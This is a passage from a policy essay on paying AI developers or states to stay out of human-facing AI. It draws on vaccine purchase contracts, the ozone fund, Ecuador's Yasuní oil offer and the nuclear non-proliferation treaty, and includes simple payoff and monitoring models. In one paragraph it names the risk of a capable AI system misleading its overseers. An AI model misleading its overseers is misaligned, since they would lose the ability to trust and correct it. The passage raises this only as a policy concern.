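Kremer and colleagues reply that a company may refuse a price that covers its manufacturing costs, because it also has to pay for new factories and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4 percent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. This implies that the health lost to a refusal would have been worth about 24 times the money saved by the lower price. However, they concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed at $2.90.

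The same reasoning supports a generous offer to AI developers, provided that keeping them out of the market is worth far more than it costs. If one leading developer refuses, the others may refuse too. The sums are very different, though. England's highest payment for an antibiotic is less than a thousandth of the about $45 billion a year that Anthropic would give up by leaving the market for human-facing AI.

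### What governments already buy from AI companies

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the US Department of Energy to speed up research with AI. The next month the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It also signed up Periodic Labs, a start-up that combines AI with automated laboratories for physics and chemistry. The large developers kept selling assistants, so taking part didn't require them to leave that market.

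Google DeepMind's December 2025 agreement with the British government covered both AI for science and AI that serves people. It offered British scientists early access to research tools, and included plans to build an automated materials laboratory and to explore using Google's Gemini models to help teachers.

A month earlier, the British government had announced an advance market commitment for AI hardware, promising to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for chips from British start-ups if the chips met its performance standards. The commitment is modelled on vaccine purchasing, but it does not keep developers out of the market for AI that serves people, because a chip that runs a protein model can usually run a chatbot too.

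These governments want useful tools and a stronger domestic industry. Demanding exclusivity would make both harder to get, because most of the companies with the best scientific models would refuse.

### Why buying science is not enough

In the earlier three-firm example, a firm earned 20 a year from human-facing AI in competition and could earn 2 from science. Suppose it can do both, and a government places enough orders to raise its science profit to 20. Human-facing products would still add 20, or 45 if its rivals had left the human-facing market. The firm earns the extra science profit whether or not it serves people, so the orders give it no reason to leave that market.

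The purchase could even help the firm sell more chatbots. Much of the cost of a modern AI system goes into research, computing equipment and staff that can serve both the scientific and the human-facing business. If scientific contracts cover some of that cost, the firm can spend more on human-facing products.

However, a very large scientific order could crowd out some human-facing use when computing power is scarce, because machines that a developer reserves for scientists can't also serve customers. Anthropic's heavy spending on short-term capacity in 2026 suggests that it had little to spare. The effect would last only until suppliers built more data centres or another developer took the customers.

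An exclusivity clause changes the firm's choice, but the government has to pay for it. Let C be the cost of the scientific work, v its value to the public and T the extra profit the firm needs to stay out of the human-facing market. The government pays C + T and receives results worth v, so its net cost is

C + T − v.

Buying research along with restraint doesn't make the restraint cheaper. With C = 10, T = 18 and v = 15, the net cost is 13, compared with 18 for paying the firm for restraint alone. But the government could have bought the same research without the clause for 10 and gained 5, so the clause still costs 18. Combining the two may make the spending easier to defend, because taxpayers get something visible for their money.

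### A contract with an exclusivity clause

Suppose a group of national laboratories signs a ten-year contract with an AI developer. The laboratories pay for scientific work at cost plus an ordinary profit. They also pay a fixed yearly fee for exclusivity, however much work they order. This delinked fee resembles the antibiotic subscription. The developer doesn't have to produce more and more results to earn it, which would be useful in fields such as virology, where some results could be dangerous.

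The contract needs a product that the buyer can measure. Computing services are the easiest to measure, because laboratories can count hours and check whether a model was available when they needed it. Mathematical proofs are also fairly easy if the developer supplies them in a form that a computer can verify. Materials are harder. If the contract had paid for each predicted crystal, the buyer would have paid for all 2.2 million from Google DeepMind's GNoME, whether or not they were useful. Poor countries paid a small part of the price of their vaccines, and Kremer and colleagues regard such co-payments as a valuable test of demand when a product is still far from ready. Laboratories could pay a small part of each order from their own budgets in the same way.

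The exclusivity clause has to cover more than the developer's own website. Otherwise the developer could move its assistant to a subsidiary, or license its model to a company that sells an assistant. The contract also has to say whether coding agents count. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with nearly finished products will lobby over technical specifications, and AI developers would stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on how the contract defines a scientific tool.

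American procurement law already restricts some of what suppliers do outside their government contracts. Since August 2020, it has generally barred federal agencies from hiring companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, even for work unrelated to the contract. Most suppliers could replace that equipment at a modest extra cost, but an AI developer that agreed to stay out of the market for AI that serves people would be giving up its main business.

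Ending the contract when the developer breaks the clause is a weak penalty on its own. In the three-firm example, with a 90 percent chance of catching a cheat, a yearly payment of 18 was enough only if the firm also stood to lose a bond of 30. The laboratories could build up that bond by placing part of each payment in escrow. If they held back a third, the bond would take five years to reach 30, and the firm could profit by cheating before then. To prevent this, the developer would have to deposit money at the start, or the laboratories would have to pay more in the early years.

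Under the vaccine contracts, companies received the subsidy early and were trusted to respect the price ceiling afterwards. That was reasonable because selling at the ceiling could still be profitable. An AI developer that had already collected its exclusivity fee would have no such reason to stay out of the market for AI that serves people, so its contract should spread the payments over time and hold some of the money back until the end.

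The developer needs protection too. Donors to the vaccine fund made legally binding pledges, and the World Bank guaranteed the money, so manufacturers didn't have to rely on a new vote every year. An NHS-style contract with only three guaranteed years would be risky for a developer that had closed its consumer business, because the buyer could offer less at renewal. A manufacturer faces the same hold-up problem once it has built a factory.

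Setting the price before a company invests is harder in AI, because the leading developers have already built their human-facing businesses. A fixed offer would work better for start-ups that haven't chosen a market yet, but it would appeal most to companies that never planned to sell a chatbot. If a government offered $1 billion a year for exclusivity, Periodic Labs would have far less to give up than Anthropic. The government would get some useful science, but the payment would restrain Periodic Labs very little, and it would be hard to tell whether it had kept the company out of any human-facing market.

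New companies also affect the two kinds of scheme differently. Gavi held back part of the vaccine fund, and Kremer and colleagues think this may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter, which increased competition and helped lower prices. An AI scheme that held back money for later entrants would attract start-ups hoping for a buyout, as a revenue pool would. Without that money, a successful newcomer would have no reason to leave the market.

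## Funds that paid states to give up a product: ozone and Ecuador's oil

Governments have also paid other governments to give up a product for good. Since 1991 richer countries have paid poorer ones to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The ozone fund has approved about $4.5 billion in grants, and production of the most harmful chemicals has almost ended. In 2007 Ecuador asked the world to pay it to leave a large oil field undrilled, but it received only about $13 million and then drilled the field.

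### What the ozone fund pays for

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Rich countries had released most of these chemicals, and poorer countries objected to paying for replacements just as their people were starting to buy refrigerators. In response, the treaty's members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund.

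The treaty's technical advisers, TEAP, describe its rules in *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). Rich countries contribute in proportion to their United Nations dues, and no country pays more than 22 percent of the total. The Fund covers the agreed incremental cost of giving up the chemicals, which can include new equipment, patents, training and scrapping old machines early.

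In 2010 the Fund approved about $4 million for Midea, a Chinese manufacturer, to convert one production line for room air conditioners. Each year the line made about 200,000 units and used about 240 tonnes of HCFC-22, a coolant that damages ozone less than CFCs do. Midea switched to propane, which does almost no harm to ozone or the climate but burns easily. It had to redesign the air conditioners and install gas detectors, ventilation and safer filling equipment. The Fund's guidelines allowed up to $6.30 in extra operating costs per kilogram of coolant, or about $1.5 million for this line. If Midea received the full allowance, about $2.5 million was left for design, equipment and training.

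The whole grant came to about $20 for each air conditioner the line made in a year, and the Fund paid it only once. Midea went on selling air conditioners, so nobody had to replace its profits. UNEP and UNIDO's *Demonstrating the Feasibility of R-290 based AC Manufacturing* (2014) describes this conversion and one at Meizhi, which made the compressors. But a grant could not guarantee a market for the new models. Inside Climate News' *Chinese Factories Want to Make Climate-Friendly Air Conditioners* reports that a US company later hindered Chinese factories that wanted to make them.

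Two rules keep the grants small. The Fund doesn't pay for the part of a factory that belongs to investors from rich countries, and TEAP takes 15 percent off its estimates for manufacturers to allow for this. The Fund also doesn't pay to convert capacity built after a cut-off date, which was July 1995 for CFCs and September 2007 for HCFCs. Without that rule, a company could build a factory just to collect a grant for converting it. A scheme that paid AI developers would need a similar cut-off date.

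The Fund has sometimes paid for closures as well. In 2013 it promised China up to $380 million to end its production of HCFCs by 2030, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). The deal also covered idle factories, which could otherwise have restarted. The World Bank (2013) reports that under an earlier programme China closed its capacity to make CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) nearly three years ahead of schedule. These grants are closer to buying out a business, but Chinese chemical companies could sell the replacements, and $380 million over 17 years is only about $22 million a year.

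By June 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its publication *Pioneering environmental change*, an average of about $130 million a year over 35 years. Anthropic would give up roughly that much every day by leaving the market for human-facing AI.

### Money, trade bans and cheap substitutes

Many of the chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) by IGSD, an environmental institute that supports the Fund, calculates that the Fund spent 7 cents for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it helped to avoid. IGSD divides $3.6 billion in grants by 51 billion tonnes. This attributes all the avoided emissions to the grants, although trade rules and new technology also contributed.

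With substitutes available, rich countries ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996 without grants, and some companies saved money. Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, spent about $1 million on new ways to clean circuit boards and saved about $4 million on solvents. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had its own replacements to sell.

China and India stayed out of the treaty until it offered them help, which is the clearest sign that the money mattered. In 1990 members set the Fund's first three-year budget at $160 million and promised to add $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had used few CFCs but could have used enormous amounts later, so they were in a strong position to hold out for payment. The extra money was still small because both could expect to buy or make substitutes.

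Trade bans put pressure on other countries. The treaty bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, unless the non-member can show that it follows the same limits. It also bars members from importing refrigerators and certain other products that contain CFCs from non-members. South Korea joined in 1992 and has not taken grants from the Fund. Taiwan can't join UN treaties, but it cut its CFC use on much the same schedule. Both depended heavily on exports, so they had good reason to comply even without payment. The bans were probably a weaker threat to China in 1990, since most of its new refrigerators were for domestic customers.

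Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that the trade restrictions deterred free riding and the payments made the treaty worthwhile for poorer countries. Their effects are hard to separate further, because members introduced both within a few years and almost every country then joined. But both depended on the substitutes. Without them, India would not have given up refrigeration for a share of $80 million, and rich members would have been reluctant to ban trade in chemicals that their hospitals and food shops still needed.

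Even a small saving tempted some factories to cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had risen since about 2012, although production was supposed to have stopped everywhere by 2010. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had gone back to using the CFC because it was cheap. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Air samples revealed the cheating even though the factories had reported nothing, but inspectors have no equivalent way to detect AI from a distance.

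The Fund's donors also have to agree on a new budget every three years. In November 2026 they settled on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million was new money, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. During the talks, allAfrica reported that the treaty's advisers had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed. If the grants stop, a factory that has already switched to propane can keep operating, but an AI developer that relied on a yearly payment in place of its main business could not.

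### Ecuador's offer

In 2007, President Rafael Correa offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil permanently in the ground in Ecuador's Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields in return for at least $3.6 billion. The fields lie under Yasuní National Park, which is part of the Amazon rainforest and one of the most biologically diverse places on earth. A case study from the Convention on Biological Diversity describes the $3.6 billion as half the revenue the state would lose. An Ecuadorian fact sheet on the International Tropical Timber Organization's website put the full loss at more than $7.2 billion and the carbon dioxide emissions avoided at 407 million tonnes.

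At that price, the world would have paid nearly $9 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, more than a hundred times IGSD's figure for the ozone fund. The comparison is rough and leaves out the value of the forest, but most of the gap exists because Ecuador needed to replace the income from ITT oil it would not sell, while Midea needed money to make the same product differently.

In August 2010 Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set up a trust fund to collect the contributions. Representatives of Ecuador, the donors and civil society sat on its steering committee, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Second Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013). The donations would pay for renewable energy projects, whose income would fund social programmes and conservation. The agreement required $100 million by the end of 2011.

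Reports of the money raised varied widely because some counted promises. The Ecologist's *Project to leave oil in ground under Yasuní park reaches $300m* reported that donors had pledged or given more than $300 million, though most wealthy governments had declined. The head of the initiative later put the fund at $330 million, including pledges, according to Gulf Times' *Ecuador conservation initiative seeks Qatar's support*. When Correa cancelled the plan in August 2013, he said the fund had received $13.3 million, or 0.37 percent of its target, and had about $116 million in remaining pledges. By then the fundraising campaign had cost about $7.3 million.

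### A guarantee without interest

Donors who gave more than $50,000 were entitled to a Yasuní Guarantee Certificate, which promised a refund if Ecuador drilled. Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (2013) explains that smaller donors had no such claim. The certificates paid no interest. If Ecuador had collected the full $3.6 billion and drilled ten years later, the repayment would have been worth only about $1.8 billion at the time of the donations, assuming a 7 percent interest rate. Donors also had to trust the Ecuadorian treasury to repay money it had already spent on dams, and Correa's government had defaulted on some of its foreign bonds in 2008 even though it could have paid them.

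Suppose Ecuador could sell the oil for V, would have to return a payment T if it drilled, and valued the undisturbed forest at G. Leaving aside interest, it does better by keeping its promise if

T + G ≥ V.

With a payment (T) of $3.6 billion and oil worth $7.2 billion (V), the forest had to be worth at least $3.6 billion to Ecuador for the deal to make financial sense. By 2013 the government had raised its estimate of the oil's value to about $18 billion, so the forest would have had to be worth more than $14 billion even if donors had paid in full. A fixed payment for AI restraint has the same weakness, because the value of what the developer gives up can rise while the payment stays the same.

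The small refunds did go out. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* shows that one of the fund's accounts fell from $7.7 million to $1.3 million during 2014. Only about $2,000 of that drop was spending, so nearly all the rest must have gone back to donors.

### Drilling, and a vote to stop

Ecuador's state oil company began pumping from ITT in 2016. By 2023 the fields produced about 55,000 barrels a day, more than a tenth of the country's oil. Campaigners had spent ten years seeking a referendum, and in August 2023 about 59 percent of voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground. The government had warned that this would cost the state about $1.2 billion a year. Most voters in Orellana, the province where the fields lie, wanted drilling to continue.

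Ecuadorians had therefore voted to leave the oil in the ground without payment, after their president had offered to do so for $3.6 billion. One explanation is that voters valued the forest more than the government did. Another is that most of them didn't expect to see much of the money, while people in Orellana had jobs to lose.

The constitutional court gave the government a year to withdraw. The government closed its first well in August 2024, as the deadline ran out, and said the work would last until 2029. By August 2025 it had closed about ten of 247 wells. The country still needed the income, and the state company could keep pumping while officials planned the closure. A payer that promised money for each closed well might have sped up the closures.

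### Why donors held back

Every country would have benefited from the avoided emissions and the saved forest, whether or not it paid. If twenty donors had each valued the result at $400 million, it would have been worth $8 billion to them together, for a total payment of $3.6 billion, but each would have preferred the other nineteen to pay. The ozone fund deals with this problem by assigning each donor a share, while Ecuador relied on voluntary contributions. Germany, the most promising early supporter, decided in 2010 not to pay into the trust fund, partly because its development minister feared that other oil producers would make the same demand.

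Donors also doubted that a later government would keep the promise. Correa gave them further reason for doubt by preparing to drill during the fundraising, and he eventually cancelled the plan himself. An ozone grant carries less of this risk, because a converted factory would have to spend money to go back to its old chemicals and might struggle to buy them legally.

Leakage was the other weakness. If Ecuador sells less oil, the price rises slightly and other producers sell more. Let s be the percentage by which other producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent, and d the percentage by which consumers cut back. The share of the missing oil that others replace is then about

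s / (s + d).

If the supply elasticity (s) is 0.5 and the demand elasticity (d) is 0.3, other producers replace about 63 percent of the oil left in the ground, and the cost of each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided worldwide rises from about $9 to about $24. These elasticities are only examples, but the cost is certain to rise unless other producers cannot expand.

Customers in both cases could switch to a substitute. Appliance makers could replace CFCs with something less damaging, which made giving up CFCs cheaper. But if Ecuador left its oil in the ground, refineries could buy oil from elsewhere, which would do the same damage to the climate and offset part of the benefit.

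### Buying the deposits outright

In *Buy Coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad considers a group of countries that want to limit climate damage and other countries that don't. If the group burns less fuel, the price falls and outsiders burn more. If the group extracts less, the price rises and outsiders extract more. To remedy this leakage, Harstad proposes that the group buy the outsiders' deposits that are barely worth extracting and leave them in the ground.

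Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel, and an outsider owns three deposits that cost $15, $58 and $61 a barrel to extract. Buying the first would cost the group about $45 a barrel, the second only $2, and the third almost nothing, because nobody would drill it at today's price. A barrel from any of them releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide, so the group buys the second and third. It can then cut its own production until the price reaches $62 without tempting the outsider to open new wells, because the group now owns the deposits that would have become profitable. The higher price also makes consumers in outsider countries use less oil, even though their governments signed no agreement.

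Under Harstad's assumptions, this achieves the same result as a treaty that every country joins. By the same reasoning, ITT seems to have been a fairly sensible field to buy. Ecuador put its loss at about $8.50 a barrel when oil sold for around $70, partly because its heavy crude was costly to produce. The same number of barrels from a cheap Saudi field would have required a much larger payment.

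Harstad assumes that the group can act as a single buyer, that it knows which deposits are marginal and that owners will sell at a price that leaves both sides better off. He also assumes that the sale is final. A government can seize a deposit it sold years earlier, particularly if the oil price has risen, so the buyer still depends on the seller's courts and future politicians. Harstad's later paper, *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2016), shows that a sale may never happen. A buyer won't pay an owner who would conserve anyway, and an owner who expects a buyer soon will conserve the resource in the meantime. The owner may have to start destroying the resource to show that the threat to destroy it is serious.

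In AI, the equivalent of a marginal deposit would be a developer that earns little from human-facing products or is about to enter the market. Such companies are cheap to buy, but Harstad's method works best when nobody can make more of the scarce input, and nothing limits the number of companies the way geology limits the number of oil fields. The buyer could instead purchase the specialized chips that developers need and leave them idle, but that would raise chip prices and encourage manufacturers to build more, unless the buyer also controlled the factories.

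### Whether a weaker assistant could be the substitute

Paying developers to hold back would cost much less if they could replace today's human-facing AI with a safer product that people would still buy. They might sell weaker assistants, which can converse but can't plan far ahead or work alone for hours, or narrower ones, such as a tutor that teaches only algebra. The payment would then have to cover only the difference in profit and the cost of switching.

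Suppose the three firms in the earlier example, which each earned 20 in competition, all switch to weaker assistants and each earn 16, including any income from science. A firm that cheats by selling a full assistant earns 32. This is less than the 45 it would earn with no competition, because some customers stay with the cheaper product. The table compares the yearly payments.

| | Leave the market | Switch to weaker assistants |
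|---|---|---|
| Profit under the agreement, before payment | 2 | 16 |
| Payment needed to sign | 18 | 4 |
| Payment needed to deter cheating, certain detection and no fine | 43 | 16 |
| Payment that meets both conditions, 90% detection and a fine of 20 | 28 | 4 |

The saving depends on how much profit Anthropic would keep if it sold a weaker assistant. If it kept 80 percent of its roughly $45 billion a year, it would need about $9 billion in compensation. If it kept 20 percent, it would need $36 billion, and the scheme would be little better than Ecuador's.

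The result may well be good for ordinary users, because they mostly ask chatbots for advice, information or help with writing, and a weaker model can handle many of those requests. The outlook for revenue is worse, because Anthropic's many coding customers pay for an agent that can finish long and difficult tasks. Developers already sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so their sales records would show how many customers are content with a weaker model. A payer could demand those records before setting a price, much as the ozone fund examines a factory's equipment and costs.

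Even if users lose little, developers may lose a lot. DuPont could earn money from its new coolants because they took years to develop and patents protected some of them, but many companies can make a weak assistant, and people can download one for free. If competition pushed each firm's profit in the example down to 5, the payment needed to sign would rise to 15, almost as much as the payment for leaving the market. A government could keep profits higher by licensing only a few sellers, but this would raise prices for users, and the free models would still be available.

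A weaker assistant also has to reduce the danger that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, which is a capable system that understands its overseers well enough to mislead them. A developer might avoid building one by limiting the ability of chatbots that know about people and training its highly capable scientific systems without that knowledge. This seems a reasonable compromise if the two stay separate, but the same company would own both and could use methods it had developed for science to improve the chatbot.

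The ozone fund paid many factories to replace CFCs with HCFCs, which members later decided to phase out too. Many factories then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but trap so much heat that members agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well. A limit on assistants could go out of date much sooner, because better training methods let small models do what only large ones could do a year or two earlier. Each time the payer lowered the limit, developers could ask for more money.

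Switching back would also be easier than it was for Midea, which had rebuilt its production line. A developer that had kept a copy of its old model could put it behind the same chat window within hours. The payer would have to require developers to delete such models, and would need some way to confirm that no copies remained.

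## Sharing technology in return for restraint

States can also offer technology in return for restraint. The best-known bargain of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on freely downloadable AI models, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In exchange, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with members that comply with inspections.

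Technology became part of the offer during the negotiations. Early American and Soviet drafts concentrated on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries that would have to forgo them complained that they were getting too little in return. The final text gives members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Besides electricity, those uses include testing whether babies are getting the right nutrients and detecting COVID faster in African laboratories, according to speakers in the US National Nuclear Security Administration's podcast series *Sharing The Atom*.

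The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of this help and inspects nuclear sites, but it can't punish a country that cheats. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the IAEA's board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or take military action.

### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of these as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined and later withdrew. This is a good record, but help with civilian nuclear technology was only one reason for it. West Germany and Japan, for example, could rely on American military protection.

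South Korea is a clearer case of restraint in return for help. In the 1970s it arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel and could have supplied a weapons programme. The United States threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor, and South Korea cancelled the plant in 1976. The United States had also called wider military ties into question, so the threat to the financing was not the only pressure. *Supply to Deny* (Rebecca Davis Gibbons, 2020) argues that some countries joined non-proliferation agreements to get nuclear help once suppliers made membership a condition.

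Nuclear suppliers tightened their conditions because of India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had given India and that used heavy water sold by the United States. Both countries had supplied these on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes, and India described the explosion as peaceful.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats, though NPT members were less likely to. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found a similar link for the IAEA's technical assistance. But a country that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors, so that desire may explain some of the correlation.

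*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) argues that the danger is overstated. A power programme attracts attention from inspectors and spies, and a country that depends on foreign suppliers has more to lose from sanctions. The type of help probably explains much of the disagreement. *Importing the Bomb* (Matthew Kroenig, 2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire weapons after receiving the most sensitive kinds of help, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. A power reactor that runs on imported fuel carries less risk, and the supplier can still withhold the fuel.

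Inspections limit misuse of the help, but only where inspectors can go. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on governing solar geoengineering, says inspections have worked well for nuclear material that states declare. They have been less effective against undeclared activity, typically because governments refused to let inspectors into suspect sites.

In 1994 North Korea made an additional bargain with the United States. It agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready. The freeze held for about eight years, while construction of the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the NPT the next year and tested a weapon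 in 2006.

### Why a rival may refuse cash

The nuclear powers already had their weapons when they offered the NPT bargain, but an AI leader would be asking a rival to drop out of a race that neither had yet won. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race of this kind between a leader and a laggard. Each side benefits from the technology it deploys, but everyone shares the risks. Both can gain if the laggard gives up one line of research, provided the leader can offer something the laggard trusts.

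A lump sum doesn't work because the laggard can take the money and keep racing, and no court can make a great power pay it back.

Paying in instalments creates the opposite problem. The leader gets further ahead each year that the laggard does no research. Suppose that after four years the laggard would have no hope of catching up and would stay out even without payment. The leader then has no reason to make a fifth payment. The laggard can foresee this, so it would do better to resume racing in the fourth year, while it still has a chance. But a leader that expects this won't make the fourth payment either, and the same reasoning rules out the third, second and first. Cash may still work if the gap grows slowly, since the laggard could then collect for decades before it stopped being a threat.

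Sharing technology can keep the gap between the leader and the laggard from growing. Suppose the leader is two years ahead, and each year hands over what it discovered two years earlier. The laggard stays two years behind without doing the research itself. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume the race no further behind than when it signed the agreement. The leader therefore has as much reason to share in the tenth year as in the first. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

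Ukraine kept no threat of this kind when it disarmed. In 1994 it agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its territory. In return it received reactor fuel from Russia, American aid, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. But once they were gone, it had much less to bargain with if Russia broke its promise.

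### A gap that is neither too large nor too small

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate.

Suppose the winner of the race gets a prize worth 100, and the laggard would win with probability p. Racing is worth 100p + 5 to the laggard, where the 5 is the value of its research even if it loses, so it never drops out on its own. The leader expects to lose 100p + 10 from the race, with 100p from the chance of losing the prize and 10 from accidents that the laggard's research might cause. Under a bargain, the leader shares technology that is worth 30 to the laggard and loses an advantage worth 20.

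| Laggard's chance of winning | Value of racing to the laggard | Cost of the race to the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 15 | The leader won't share |
| 15% | 20 | 25 | Both accept |
| 35% | 40 | 45 | The laggard won't stop |

Both sides accept when the laggard's chance of winning is between 10 and 25 percent. Below that range, the laggard is too weak for the leader to gain from the bargain, though the laggard will go on doing risky research. Above it, the laggard would rather try for the prize. If the prize were worth only 40, the laggard would accept however small the gap, even with an equal chance of winning.

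In this example, the leader loses 20 by sharing its technology and the laggard gains 30, partly because the laggard doesn't have to pay to repeat the research. Cash has no such advantage, since a payment of 30 costs the payer 30.

### What AI proposals offer, and to whom

Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of "The Windfall Clause", proposed an AI version of the nuclear bargain called "Chips for Peace" in 2024. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on bargains between states, a coalition probably led by the United States would agree to regulate AI safety at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would share the benefits of AI with each other to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

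*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things states could share: resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and trained staff; access to finished systems; and a portion of the money that AI earns. The main recipients would be low- and middle-income countries. Some of the aims are charitable, but a donor could also make access conditional on following safety rules. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use such conditions to coerce weaker ones. They also note that sharing may be unnecessary if the market spreads AI anyway, and people in most countries can already use ChatGPT and its main rivals.

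*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government safety institutes would oversee audits of the model and its developer, and member states would have to pause development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The paper considers attracting members by sharing AI resources and technology with states that are behind the leaders in AI. It also discusses an earlier proposal under which states could earn certification only if they restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members.

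Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would reward states for regulating the most powerful AI by giving them access to the most valuable equipment, advanced AI chips. A state could import the chips only if a new international agency had certified its regulation. Each chip would have an identification number in a shared registry, and auditors would check at random that it was where its owner claimed. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Each type of civilian equipment that nuclear suppliers control because it could help make a bomb has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But he says the plan would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train powerful models with fewer chips, or with chips spread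 across many sites.

These proposals mainly call for safety rules. None calls for a state to give up human-facing AI, which would usually cost far more. O'Keefe's "burdens associated with regulation" are closer to the incremental cost of switching to a safer product than to the opportunity cost of leaving a market. A country might agree to audits in return for chips but refuse to close its most profitable software companies for the same chips.

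### States without a leading developer

A state with no company near the front of the AI race gives up little by signing, because it has no domestic chatbot industry to lose. Access to good medical models or a few thousand chips could easily be enough to make signing worthwhile.

Each of these states offers the payer little restraint, but together they could prevent leakage. A developer that faced a ban in California might move its staff and data centres to a country outside the agreement, and investors might fund a new company there. If most countries that could host the developer depended on the agreement for their chips, it would have fewer places to go.

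A poor country might still refuse to close its market to human-facing AI. Its citizens may have fewer doctors and teachers than people in rich countries, and so more to gain from an AI tutor or medical adviser. Sharing scientific discoveries would replace only some of those benefits.

### The United States and China

Scholefield and colleagues think an effective treaty has to include the United States and China. Neither is likely to stop in return for the kind of help that would satisfy a country without a leading developer.

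The most obvious thing to offer China is advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts. China also seems to have less to lose from such a deal at present, since its AI companies earn far less than Anthropic and OpenAI. However, Chinese leaders presumably care more about future power than current sales, and they might not trust the United States to keep supplying chips once China stopped competing.

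*Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing, such as giving another country money or monitored access to a model, leaves the balance of power between the two countries roughly unchanged. Power-sharing changes that balance, for instance by giving China a say in how the United States uses its most advanced systems. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that China might need power-sharing before it would stop developing extremely advanced AI, because otherwise the United States could break the agreement and China would have gained little in return for stopping.

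Shared technology is a weaker incentive for the United States because its companies already have most of what others could offer. Its main reward would be China's restraint. Allies could add some pressure, since the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But the United States protects Taiwan and provides technology that ASML needs, so neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands could easily threaten to cut off American supplies.

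Governments that struck a bargain would also each have to compensate their own companies or force them to comply. Chinese restraint might reassure the White House, but it wouldn't replace the income Anthropic's shareholders would lose. Belfield suggests denying large numbers of chips to companies that refuse government oversight, and a government could do the same to a company that refused to stop selling assistants.

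### How a payment can replace some monitoring

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, works out how much monitoring two countries need to keep a joint pause in AI development. Each country gets a payoff of C if both keep the pause and R if both race. A country that secretly advances gets T if the other doesn't find out in time, where T > C > R. If inspectors expose the advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the country that cheated gets only R.

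Let w be the number of months in which a response would still be useful, and m the average rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, in findings per month. A cheat escapes detection for the whole period with probability e^(−mw), so keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

C ≥ R + e^(−mw) × (T − R).

Solving for m gives

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

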